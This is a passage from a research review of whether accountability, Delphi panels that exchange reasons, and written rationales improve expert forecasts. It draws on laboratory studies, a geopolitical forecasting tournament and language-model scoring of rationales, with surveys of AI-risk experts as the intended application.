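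These studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so they can't show whether explaining oneself helped or answering for results hurt. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) added a comparison group that had nothing to justify. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous a bug was, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre, by looking at its legs, antennae, wings and spots. They made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 randomly chosen estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. The better that person did, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs.

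In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features affected one another, and the researchers expected that justification would push people from memory to rules and so make them worse. In the second, with 110 people, the answer was a simple sum:

toxicity = 4a + 3b + 2c + d

In two experiments in which people made estimates about bugs, the researchers expected justification to help, but it made no clear difference in either. In the first, the typical error on new bugs was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for those who hadn't, and the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by more than five to one. In the second, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8, and the data favoured "no improvement" over "improvement" by about eleven to one.

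Explaining an estimate did lower people's confidence in it. They expected it to be further from the truth than the estimates just before and after, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was gone by the next bug. Participants learned that they had to explain an estimate only after giving it, so explaining it could lower their confidence but couldn't make the estimate more accurate. People who gave better explanations weren't noticeably more accurate, and most explanations were superficial.

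Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability was harmful by comparison. They concede that 20 explanations in 250 trials may have been too few to change participants' habits, and that paying people for every accurate estimate may have made all of them somewhat accountable for outcomes.

### Ten months in a forecasting tournament

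A chapter on intelligence analysis from the National Academies warned that accountability is "no panacea" and called for careful field trials before anyone relied on it. Such trials remain uncommon. In *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, 3,266 managers at one company rated 17,149 employees, and an accountability measure did not narrow the gaps in ratings between white and minority employees. That experiment concerned bias in ratings that could not be checked against correct answers.

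The best field test of accuracy took place in the last year of the US intelligence agency's geopolitical tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people, some working alone and others in teams, to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Between August 2014 and June 2015, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and change their forecasts at any time. All of them took a 90-minute training course that included advice to look for sets of similar past cases (comparison classes).

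Forecasters in the outcome group received accuracy scores and a ranking as questions resolved, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score for how they worked, and the organisers told them that accuracy would not count. Half of this score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in rationales. For the other half, about eleven other forecasters rated each rationale on how useful it was and how well it applied the training. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

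The main results are Brier scores for each group's average forecast. Chang and colleagues used Brier's original scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| Nothing (separate platform) | 0.411 |

The bottom row is the least trustworthy because the forecasters with no accountability used a different platform, joined through press coverage, met fewer entry requirements, and received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, about the same as the trained ones. But the comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from the effects of seeing one's scores or of differences in who took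 part. The tournament is therefore good evidence that outcome accountability works better than process accountability, and only suggestive evidence that process accountability works better than none.

The advantage of outcome accountability also grew with time. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions that opened early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Over the whole season, the difference between individuals was small, at 0.018 in squared distance from the outcome, and it was indistinguishable from chance when measured in plain distance. The difference between the groups' average forecasts was about three times larger. The two figures come from different calculations, but one possible explanation is that people who follow the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.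 If so, an organiser who averages forecasts would lose more accuracy from process accountability than any single expert would.

Among process forecasters who worked alone, 78% stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

The process group did worse even though it had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, and in all three groups the forecasters who reported using them were more accurate. A habit that accurate forecasters share needn't make others more accurate when they are rewarded for adopting it. A forecaster who adds links because she has been reading widely will probably improve, whereas one who adds them to look diligent may not.

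*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, a later analysis of the same project by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, pooled four years of the tournament and estimated the separate effect of each measure the organisers had tried. Process accountability added about 21 words to a rationale and was associated with a gain in accuracy of 0.04 standardised units, or 4% of the typical spread between forecasters on a question. Training was associated with a gain of 0.09 and working in a team with a gain of 0.18.

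Even 0.04 may overstate the effect. Process accountability existed only in the fourth year, so the estimate could partly reflect other differences between years. Within the fourth year, trained people working alone averaged 0.00 in the process group and 0.01 without a process score. Teams averaged 0.18 and 0.21. In both comparisons, the process group wrote rationales that were more than a third longer but was no more accurate.

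The longer rationales did help their readers. Chang's team showed rationales from all three groups to forecasters from another part of the tournament and recorded whether the readers then changed their own forecasts. They did so after 10.6% of readings when the writer came from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. A change improved the reader's forecast 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the writer was in. So process accountability made people more persuasive without making the advice in each rationale any better, which was useful in this tournament because most changes were improvements.

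### Why the tournament and the laboratory disagree

Process accountability either beat outcome accountability or made no difference in the laboratory, but it lost in the tournament. The kind of question probably explains part of this difference. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* reports that when people learned to make predictions from unreliable clues, process accountability led them to conform too much to a prescribed rule, and outcome accountability led them to depart from it too readily. When a formula determines the right answer, as it did for the poisonous bugs, people do worse if they abandon a good rule. Guidelines don't cover world politics as well, and forecasters there lose more by sticking to them.

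Study length also matters. Most laboratory studies last a single session, in which the pressure to be right causes stress and teaches people little. The tournament gave its outcome group months of scores to learn from, and the gap developed as would be expected if they did learn. The result may therefore be due as much to the frequent scores as to the feeling of being accountable for them.

The two kinds of study also used different audiences. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that people in most laboratory experiments don't know what their evaluators count as good reasoning, so they look for an approach they could defend to anybody. Forecasters in the tournament's process group could satisfy their judges by following a list of approved practices, and they knew that nobody would score their accuracy. Two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions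 were therefore missing, so the group's modest results are consistent with their account. The hybrid group, which had the same list but also answered for accuracy, did nearly as well as the outcome group and wrote nearly as persuasively as the process group.

Wording may explain some of the rest. Patil and colleagues argue that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sends a different message from "justify your views", and that laboratory researchers may have treated their process groups with more respect than their outcome groups. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not a finding.

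Questions about AI catastrophe are more like the tournament's questions than the laboratory's, because no formula determines the answer. But they resolve too slowly to give experts the stream of results that the outcome group learned from. A doctoral thesis from Tetlock's university, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), gives another reason to expect little from accountability. AI risk is both very unpredictable and politically charged, and across the thesis's studies, accountability in general did not improve judgments on questions of either kind and sometimes made them worse.

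An organiser could still hold experts accountable for accuracy on questions that resolve within months, such as next year's benchmark scores or reported incidents, and ask about 2050 in the same survey. The tournament's forecasters improved on later questions as well as on the ones they had already answered, which is encouraging. But those later questions were of the same kind and resolved on the same timescale, and it is much less clear that practice at predicting next year's benchmarks would improve predictions of a catastrophe.

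## Do Delphi panels gain accuracy from reading one another's reasons?

In the geopolitical tournament, forecasters who changed their forecasts after reading other people's rationales usually improved them. The Delphi method is built around that kind of exchange. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s to pool experts' knowledge without the drawbacks of a meeting. In a meeting, the person who talks most tends to have the most influence, people want the group's approval, and few like to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Delphi panellists never meet, and they learn what the others think only through the organiser.

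### Four rounds of questions

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes the classical form with an example from a RAND forecasting study, in which the panel estimated the world's population in 2000.

| Round | What panellists receive | What they send back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | An estimate, and a rating of their own competence on the question |
| 2 | The panel's median and the range of the middle half of its answers | A revised estimate, with reasons |
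| 3 | The new median and range, and a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates | A revised estimate, and criticism of any reasons they find unconvincing |
| 4 | The new median and range, and a summary of the criticisms | A final estimate |

The organiser takes the median of the final estimates as the panel's answer. In Brown's example, panellists with low population estimates expected birth control to spread, or war and disease to kill many people. Those with high estimates expected better medicine and farming. By the third round they were arguing about birth and death rates. They expected deaths to fall from 19 per 1,000 people a year to between 10 and 17, and births from 36 to between 15 and 26. The panel therefore disagreed more about births than about deaths, which nobody could have seen from the population estimates alone.

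Many organisers ask for reasons only from outliers, the panellists whose answers fall in the top or bottom quarter. This saves effort and gets explanations from the people whose views the rest of the panel is least likely to have considered.

Most laboratory experiments on Delphi use a much simpler procedure. Students answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, then see the group's median and quartiles (the figures that mark off the middle half of the answers) and answer again. They don't see one another's reasons, so much of the evidence that Delphi works is about the effect of statistical feedback alone.

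A newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), adds conversation. Each expert first researches the problem and gives a private estimate, usually using the four-step question. The experts then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator's help, comparing evidence and checking that they have all read the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

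Old RAND results give some reason to worry about the discussion step. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) had 23 people answer 20 almanac questions, see the group's median and quartiles, and answer again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third private answer. After they saw the numbers, the group's median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. After the discussion, it improved on nine and got worse on eight. Dalkey also describes a study by Robert Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic series. Two Delphi groups later met to discuss nine of their forecasts, and the discussion made seven of them worse. These results may not apply to IDEA, which gives experts time to look for evidence and lets them keep disagreeing. Dalkey's volunteers had only their general knowledge to share, and Campbell's groups had to reach a consensus.

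### What numbers alone achieve

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, compared the accuracy of Delphi groups with that of other methods. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of answers from people who had exchanged no information. They were less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured methods.

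They also warned against generalising from this record, because the laboratory procedure differs so much from the original one. Experimenters often hadn't controlled how much the panellists knew or what kind of feedback they received. A count of wins also doesn't show how large the wins were, and the RAND experiments suggest that they can be small. Across Dalkey's experiments, the group's median improved on 89 questions between the first and second rounds, stayed the same on 80 and got worse on 51, so it improved in 64% of the cases in which it changed.

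In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) repeated the exercise with 151 students and forecasts of events up to six months away. On the 32 questions they could score, the group's answer improved in 35% of cases, stayed the same in 54% and got worse in 11%. For groups that gave single estimates, the typical error fell only from a factor of about 2.7 to about 2.6.

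Some of any gain might come from being asked twice, since people may think again even without seeing what others said. Dalkey tested this by having students answer the same 20 questions a day apart with no feedback. The median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In a group that saw the median and quartiles, it improved on eight and got worse on five. In a further test without feedback, it improved on four and got worse on seven. The differences are small, but they suggest that seeing the median and quartiles helped somewhat.

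### Converging without improving

The spread of answers in these experiments shrank much faster than the error. Dalkey and Brown divided the group's error by the spread of its members' answers, and this ratio rose between rounds on 29 of the 32 forecasting questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error hardly changed, the spread on a typical question must have fallen by nearly half. Dalkey and Brown call this overconvergence. Reporting the final range as the panel's uncertainty would make the panel look much surer than its accuracy justified.

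Suppose three panellists estimate the number of telephones in a country at 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000, and the true figure is 90,000. Each then sees the panel's average and may move halfway towards it.

| Who moves | Estimates afterwards (thousands) | New average (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20, 40, 90 | 50 |
| Everybody | 35, 45, 70 | 50 |
| Only the two who are wrong | 35, 45, 90 | 57 |
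| Only the one who is right | 20, 40, 70 | 43 |

If everybody moves by the same proportion, the panel agrees more closely and its average doesn't change. In general, if panellist *i* starts at xᵢ and moves a fraction wᵢ of the way to the average M, the new average is

M + average of wᵢ(M − xᵢ)

The gaps between the panellists' estimates and their average cancel out, so if everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, it doesn't change. The average improves only if the people further from the truth move more than those closer to it. A median is even harder to shift, because someone's estimate has to cross it.

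Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them, so the changes pulled the average towards the better estimates. But whether and how far people moved depended mostly on their distance from the median, and much less on their distance from the truth. Dalkey called these effects the "pull of the median" and the "pull of the true". In the telephone example, the only person who is right is under the most pressure to move. Groups whose first answer was already very accurate also tended to get worse, because almost any change took them further from the truth.

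RAND tried to make panelists less likely to copy the median by withholding it. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, told each person only where her answer ranked in the group, as a percentile. Someone at the 90th percentile would know that her estimate was high but wouldn't have a number to copy. These groups became no more accurate than those that saw the median and quartiles.

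Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from research in social psychology that anonymity removes only part of the pressure to conform. A panellist who sounds confident may gain influence even if she knows no more than the others, and a visible consensus can draw people away from a minority view that is correct. People also resist changing their minds when they should, because they give too much weight to their own opinions relative to other people's. These tendencies don't cancel out, because if most of the panel is wrong, a stubborn majority and a wavering minority will both make the final answer worse.

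Rationales are supposed to help by giving panellists a better guide than the majority view. If the person who said 90,000 explains that she once worked for the country's telephone company, the others have a good reason to move towards her estimate, and she has a good reason to keep it. Bolger and Wright therefore recommend asking panellists for detailed reasoning and using it as the feedback. Wright and Rowe's *Group-based judgmental forecasting* similarly concludes that changes of opinion are most likely to be justified when a group is varied and protects minority opinions.

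### Do the reasons help?

Dalkey ran the most direct early test. One group answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. Anyone whose second answer fell outside the middle half of the first answers had to explain why. The organisers summarised these reasons and showed them to the group, along with the new median and quartiles, before everyone answered a third time. A comparison group saw only the numbers. The group that exchanged reasons was no more accurate and improved no more between rounds. In an earlier experiment with reasons, which had no comparison group, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

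In a 1964 RAND experiment that Brown describes, staff who received feedback from one another over four questionnaires agreed more closely than staff who answered twice without feedback. But when Brown compared the two groups' second answers, those of the feedback group were no more accurate.

These experiments were small, with only about 20 questions each, and could easily have missed a modest benefit. They were also a poor test of whether sharing reasons helps, because a student who has never seen a figure for telephones in Africa can explain how she guessed but probably can't tell the others much that they don't know. Dalkey recognised that all the extra feedback in his experiments consisted of more opinions, and he thought that hard information might do better than "piling opinion on opinion".

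Dalkey, Brown and Cochran tested that idea in the same 1970 study that tried percentiles. They gave one group a single relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. People changed more of their answers, and the group's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. Dalkey and Brown give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The typical error fell from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2 in the groups that received a fact, and from 3.3 to 3.1 in the groups that saw only the numbers.

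The organisers chose the fact, knew it was true and presumably knew it would help, but another panellist's rationale comes with none of those guarantees. So the result doesn't show that rationales improve accuracy, though it does suggest that the checkable facts in them are likely to be useful. An expert who writes that a particular type of attack succeeded in three of the last five known attempts gives the panel something to check and use, whereas one who writes "I think this is likely because capabilities are advancing quickly" only adds another opinion. Brown suggests that panellists could list the facts that would help them answer, and a "resource analyst" working for the organiser could look them up and circulate them with their sources.

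Later research used forecasts instead of almanac questions. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), also by Rowe and Wright, reports an experiment in which people forecast economic and political events under three versions of the procedure, with different kinds of feedback or none. Accuracy improved in all three, including the one with no feedback, so these forecasters, unlike Dalkey's students, gained something just from answering again. Rowe and Wright thought the similar gains came about in different ways, but the gain without feedback means that when a panel exchanges reasons, improvement between rounds isn't enough to show that the reasons caused it.

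The largest of these tests of whether people change their minds for the better is *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). The main practical obstacle to such tests is that a real panel of 19 people counts as only one observation, so the researchers simulated the panels. They first had 30 people answer ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether North Korea's leader would announce that his country was giving up nuclear weapons, and write reasons for their answers. They then recruited 252 others, who each answered the questions with a reason and a confidence report, read between 6 and 18 of the stored answers with their rationales, and could revise their own. To each participant, this looked like an ordinary two-round Delphi, but the researchers had chosen the stored answers so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant.

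People changed only a little over one answer in ten, even in the conditions where they switched most. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, though on one question many more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Neither the number of rationales nor the variety of arguments in them had a detectable effect on accuracy. People who scored higher on a test of openness to opposing evidence switched more often, but less confident people did not. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, however, in which people forecast Australian rules football, those who were less confident were more likely to change their forecasts.

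The balance between good and bad changes is less discouraging than it looks. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right at first, so more people could switch to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 65 were right at first and five switched in each direction. Then 14% of the people who were wrong switched, but only 8% of those who were right. If the real figures were similar, the rationales did some good that the experiment's design obscured. The researchers showed everyone a two-to-one majority against their own answer, even when that answer was right. In a real panel whose members are mostly right, most people would find that the majority agreed with them, and the pressure to switch would fall mainly on those who were wrong.

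It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the reasons, because nobody saw the opposing answers without them. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure too, as Bolger and colleagues note. Someone whose confidence in "yes" falls from 80% to 60% after reading a good objection still answers "yes". The tournament's forecasters gave probabilities and could make small adjustments, which may partly explain why so many more of their changes were improvements. They were also experienced volunteers in a long competition, not people recruited online for a single session.

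Rationales should be more useful to an AI risk panel than to any of these groups, because its members may know different things. A security researcher, a biologist and an economist could each supply facts that the others lack, as RAND's organisers did in 1970. The benefit would depend on the experts writing those facts down, which an instruction to "explain your answer" doesn't require. It would also depend on the rest of the panel being able to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

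### Drop-out and overload

Exchanging reasons also takes time, and panellists who lose patience may leave. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran an experiment inside a real Delphi study. Between rounds, some experts received only the others' rationales, and the rest also received summary statistics. More experts dropped out of the group that received both. Both groups had rationales to read, so the reading doesn't easily explain the difference. Some experts may have seen from the statistics that few others shared their view and decided there was no point in continuing.

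The experts changed their opinions by similar amounts in both groups. In one part of the questionnaire, however, agreement fell among those who received only rationales. That is a failure if the goal is consensus, but it could equally mean that the experts had discovered real grounds for disagreement. The study can't show which, because it measured agreement and not accuracy. In the third round, the experts said they preferred to have both kinds of feedback and rated the rationales as slightly more useful, but the people who disliked the feedback most may have dropped out before then.

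Drop-out can also produce a false consensus. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, cite research suggesting that when drop-out is high, dissenters are more likely than others to leave. Suppose that seven members of a ten-person panel put a risk at 10% and three put it at 40%. If two of the dissenters leave, the average falls from 19% to about 14% and the panel appears to have converged, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed.

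Belton and colleagues also looked at how much reading panellists can cope with, using what appears to be the same 252-person experiment as Bolger and colleagues. Participants in the largest simulated panels, of 19 members, had 180 answers and rationales to read over the ten questions. They found the work no more demanding than people in panels of seven did, and on average it was rated about as taxing as a video game. More than 80% of participants, whatever the size of their panel, rated their enjoyment above the midpoint of the scale.

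Belton and colleagues suspect that people in the largest panels began to skim when the rationales offered varied arguments. When the rationales on each side all made the same argument, the average time people spent rose from 41 minutes in panels of seven to 63 minutes in panels of 19. When the arguments varied, the average peaked at 58 minutes in panels of 13 and fell to 47 in panels of 19, although there was more to read. If people were skimming, they did so in the condition where careful reading had most to offer. The times varied a great deal from person to person, so this evidence is only suggestive. Paid volunteers reading short rationales may also be more patient than busy experts reading long ones.

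Panels on AI risk can be much larger. The survey by Saeri's team had 272 experts, too many for anyone to read every rationale on every question, so somebody has to select or summarise them. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, from an online forecasting textbook, gives this job to the facilitator, who must also notice which issues deserve the experts' attention. The facilitator therefore has a good deal of influence over what the panel ends up believing. A summary of the most common arguments will leave out a reason that only one person gave, and if that person is right, the others will see only that her number is far from theirs.

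## Do forecasters who give better reasons and sources forecast better?

A facilitator choosing which reasons to pass on wants to know whether people who give good reasons also tend to be right. Forecasting tournaments can help answer this because their organisers keep each forecast with its rationale and later score the forecast against what happened.

Most of the evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which sponsors research for US intelligence agencies. Five research teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its forecasters answered questions such as whether six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and they could choose whether to explain their answers.

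Many of the forecasters explained very little. The platform offered a menu of stock phrases, and "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. According to Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, the ten most common short phrases make up about 175,000 of the 424,764 rationales. Forecasters used these phrases even though rationales were optional, so requiring explanations is likely to produce many like them.

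### What accurate forecasters write

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website where rationales are also optional. They excluded forecasts with little or no explanation and those by people who rarely wrote one, which left 55,099 of 426,909 forecasts. They then compared the writing of the 500 most accurate forecasters with that of the 500 least accurate.

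The accurate forecasters wrote longer rationales, averaging about 69 words against 47 for the less accurate ones. They also hedged more, used less emotional language, and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. A program given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zong and colleagues also examined notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. When they compared each analyst's better forecasts with the same analyst's worse ones, the notes with the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. Both results can be true if good forecasters generally hedge more than bad ones, but each person is more often right when she feels surer. An organiser who has one answer from each expert can't tell whether hedging reflects a better forecaster or a less certain forecast.

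Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for two habits. The first was using a comparison class. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster didn't use one, writing that "When Kim feels ignored he goes to great lengths" to get attention. Another did, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives some idea of how often such launches happen. The second habit was weighing opposing views, which psychologists call dialectical complexity. Words like "however" are a clue that a forecaster is doing this.

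The researchers used software to score rationales for both habits, then compared each person's average scores over a year with their accuracy that year. Across 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with using comparison classes and 0.28 with weighing opposing views, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving more reasons for the same conclusion was a weaker sign of accuracy, which fits Koriat's finding that writing supporting reasons did not improve calibration. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the two correlations were only 0.18 and 0.20, and writing more words had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy.

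Part of the 0.32 probably comes from pooling different groups. The yearly records include superforecasters, whom the organisers had picked for their accuracy, and people they had taught to look for comparison classes.

In the tournament's last year, forecasters also ticked a box to show whether they had considered a comparison class. The ticks often didn't match the software's reading of the same people's rationales, and they had a weaker correlation with accuracy (0.15, against 0.33 for the software's reading). So a written rationale seems to be a better record of how someone reasoned than their own report, which is a reason to collect rationales even if writing them doesn't help the forecaster.

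### Scoring reasons with a language model

Because software that looks for particular words misses a lot, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the rationales. They drew up sixty reasoning patterns from research on judgment, such as using past data, relying on gut feeling, or presenting evidence for only one answer. For most, they predicted in advance whether the pattern would go with better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o rated each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to weight the patterns and produce a single score, always testing the weights on data not used to set them.

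They used each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts. They measured each forecast's accuracy against the median of the previous 11 forecasters on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy questions. The language model's score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. For people who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the score for their average rationale correlated at 0.51 with their season-long accuracy. Older text-analysis methods had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39, respectively.

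A match between the probability and the forecaster's words counted most in a forecast's favour. Calling an event very unlikely and then giving it 40%, for example, is a mismatch. Extreme confidence and one-sided evidence counted most against a forecast.

The figure for forecasters is larger mainly because luck matters less over many questions. Suppose that luck contributes 24 times as much as skill to the variance of people's scores on a single question. Even a perfect measure of skill would then have a correlation with the score on one question of only

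1 / √(1 + 24) = 0.20

but its correlation with the average score over ten questions would be

1 / √(1 + 24/10) = 0.54

The same relationship can evidently look weak across single forecasts and strong across forecasters, although the 24 is invented and the language model's score is far from a perfect measure of skill.

The two figures also use different measures of accuracy. Unlike the measure for single forecasts, the seasonal measure covers the whole time a question was open, so it rewards people who revise their forecasts as news arrives. Some of the 0.51 may therefore reflect diligence in returning to a question, which probably goes along with writing careful rationales.

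The score distinguished weak forecasts from average ones better than it distinguished average ones from strong ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by this score, the lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the benchmark and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy hardly improved above the third group. A bad rationale therefore suggests a weak forecast, but an excellent rationale is only slightly better evidence of accuracy than a decent one. When the researchers compared forecasters rather than single forecasts, accuracy kept improving as the score rose, though more slowly.

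### Why human readers did worse

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they followed the training guidelines. The researchers later obtained helpfulness ratings from a separate experiment on teams, in which people forecast quantities that became known in summer 2025. The table compares these ratings with the language model's scores.

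| Rationales | Scored by | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 5,190 rated rationales | Language model | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Tournament, 5,190 rated rationales | Human readers | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, 42,809 rationales | Language model | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2025 experiment, 42,809 rationales | Human readers | 0.19 | 0.33 |

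Readers in the tournament gave longer rationales higher ratings. The correlation between rating and length (measured as the square root of the word count) was 0.62, although length was unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Readers also hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of inaccuracy in this sample. Two readers' ratings of the same rationales typically had a correlation of only 0.33.

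The comparison wasn't quite fair to the tournament's readers, though. They saw only each forecast's rationale, while the language model was also given the probability and could check whether the two matched. The model's training data, which included text written after the tournament, might also have contained the outcomes of some of the questions from 2011 to 2015. The 2025 experiment rules out that second advantage, since the model's training data ended in October 2023. In that experiment, the readers judged single forecasts slightly better than the model did, but the model was still better at telling good forecasters from bad ones.

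Length was again the best predictor of the readers' ratings in 2025. Members of a Delphi panel have to decide whose reasons to trust. If they mistake length for quality, as these readers did, they may move their estimates towards those of whoever writes the most.

### Using reasons to combine forecasts

An organiser could also drop the forecasts with the worst reasons before combining the rest. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tried this on the first thirty forecasts for each question, keeping the ten or twenty with the best scores. Selecting forecasts by the score of each one's rationale alone did little to improve the median forecast. A median already limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts, so removing them changes little.

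Selecting people by the average quality of their rationales over the season worked better, as did selecting them by their accuracy in the previous season. But an organiser couldn't have calculated the rationale averages when combining the forecasts, because they included rationales that people wrote later.

Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, report a larger benefit. They trained a neural network on forecasts from Good Judgment Open to answer each question on each day it was open, and tested it on 88 new questions. A simple vote that gave more weight to more confident forecasts was right on 78.0% of days. The network was right on 79.4% when given the probabilities and the question's wording, and on 81.3% when also given the rationales.

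They conclude that the method helps most on the hardest questions, where the full network was right on 64% of days and the simple vote on 29%. But they defined the hardest questions as those the simple vote got wrong most often, so almost any other method would have looked good on them. The network without rationales was right on 59% of those days, so the rationales account for only a small part of the gain. On the easier three-quarters of the questions, the simple vote beat the network.

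Kotamraju and Blanco also read 400 rationales, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones. The wrong forecasts more often lacked a logical argument (62.5% against 47.5%) and more often referred to earlier forecasts by the writer or other people (31.5% against 16%). Rejecting every forecast without a logical argument would have excluded nearly half of the correct ones. These rationales all came from days when the network got the answer wrong, so they may not be typical.

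### Do sources go with accuracy?

Tournament data give only weak support to the idea behind asking experts for sources, which is that someone who can point to evidence is more likely to be right. Zong and colleagues found that their most accurate forecasters quoted outside sources more often than the least accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found the same in the Good Judgment Project, where better forecasters also included more links, but quotations didn't predict accuracy among the paid workers who forecast in 2019. They suggest that citing a source may matter less when forecasters can read each other's rationales, as those workers could, because the information spreads quickly. A link can then help the group without showing that the person who posted it is a better forecaster.

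Team members also posted more links than people working alone, even in rationales of the same length, and teams were more accurate for other reasons too. So the connection between links and accuracy in the pooled data may have little to do with the evidence in the linked sources.

Eight of the sixty patterns concern where forecasters got their information, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues predicted that all eight would be associated with better forecasts. The patterns for citing news, data or an authority had no weight in the combined score, either for single forecasts or for forecasters. The only sourcing patterns that had any weight were about agreeing with teammates or drawing on their insights.

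When the researchers put every pattern into one regression, drawing on easily found news was associated with better forecasts (coefficient 0.034) and accepting a source uncritically with worse ones (−0.028). Using sources that took more effort to find showed no advantage. Fewer than 1% of rationales discussed whether a source was reliable, too few to test whether doing so went with better forecasts.

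Human readers were more impressed by sources than these results justify. In a model of what earned high ratings in the tournament, the use of easily found news had the third-largest weight, after length and reliance on facts. An expert who expects reviewers to read her rationale therefore has a reason to add a citation even if it didn't affect her estimate.

None of these studies tested requiring forecasters to cite sources. The accountability trial inside the tournament came closest, because it rewarded including links as one of several good habits. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that it was associated with only a very small gain in accuracy.

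### Would requiring reasons improve forecasts?

All of these correlations describe people who chose to explain themselves, so they can't show how requiring rationales would affect accuracy. A direct test would require rationales from one randomly chosen group of forecasters, leave them optional for another, and compare the groups' accuracy. None of the tournament analyses described here includes that comparison.

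The simplest alternative explanation is that good forecasters have better reasons to write down. The best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy in one season of the tournament was her accuracy in the previous season, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation for the language model's assessment of her rationales was 0.55. Forecasting skill seems fairly stable, and rationales may reflect it without improving it.

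People who wrote rationales were somewhat better forecasters than those who didn't. People with at least one proper rationale in a season scored on average 0.06 above the mean of everyone who answered the same questions, and people with at least ten scored 0.13 above it. These scores are fractions of the typical spread between forecasters on a question, so the gap is modest. But a requirement to write rationales would mainly affect people who now write none, so these data contain no rationales from them to study.

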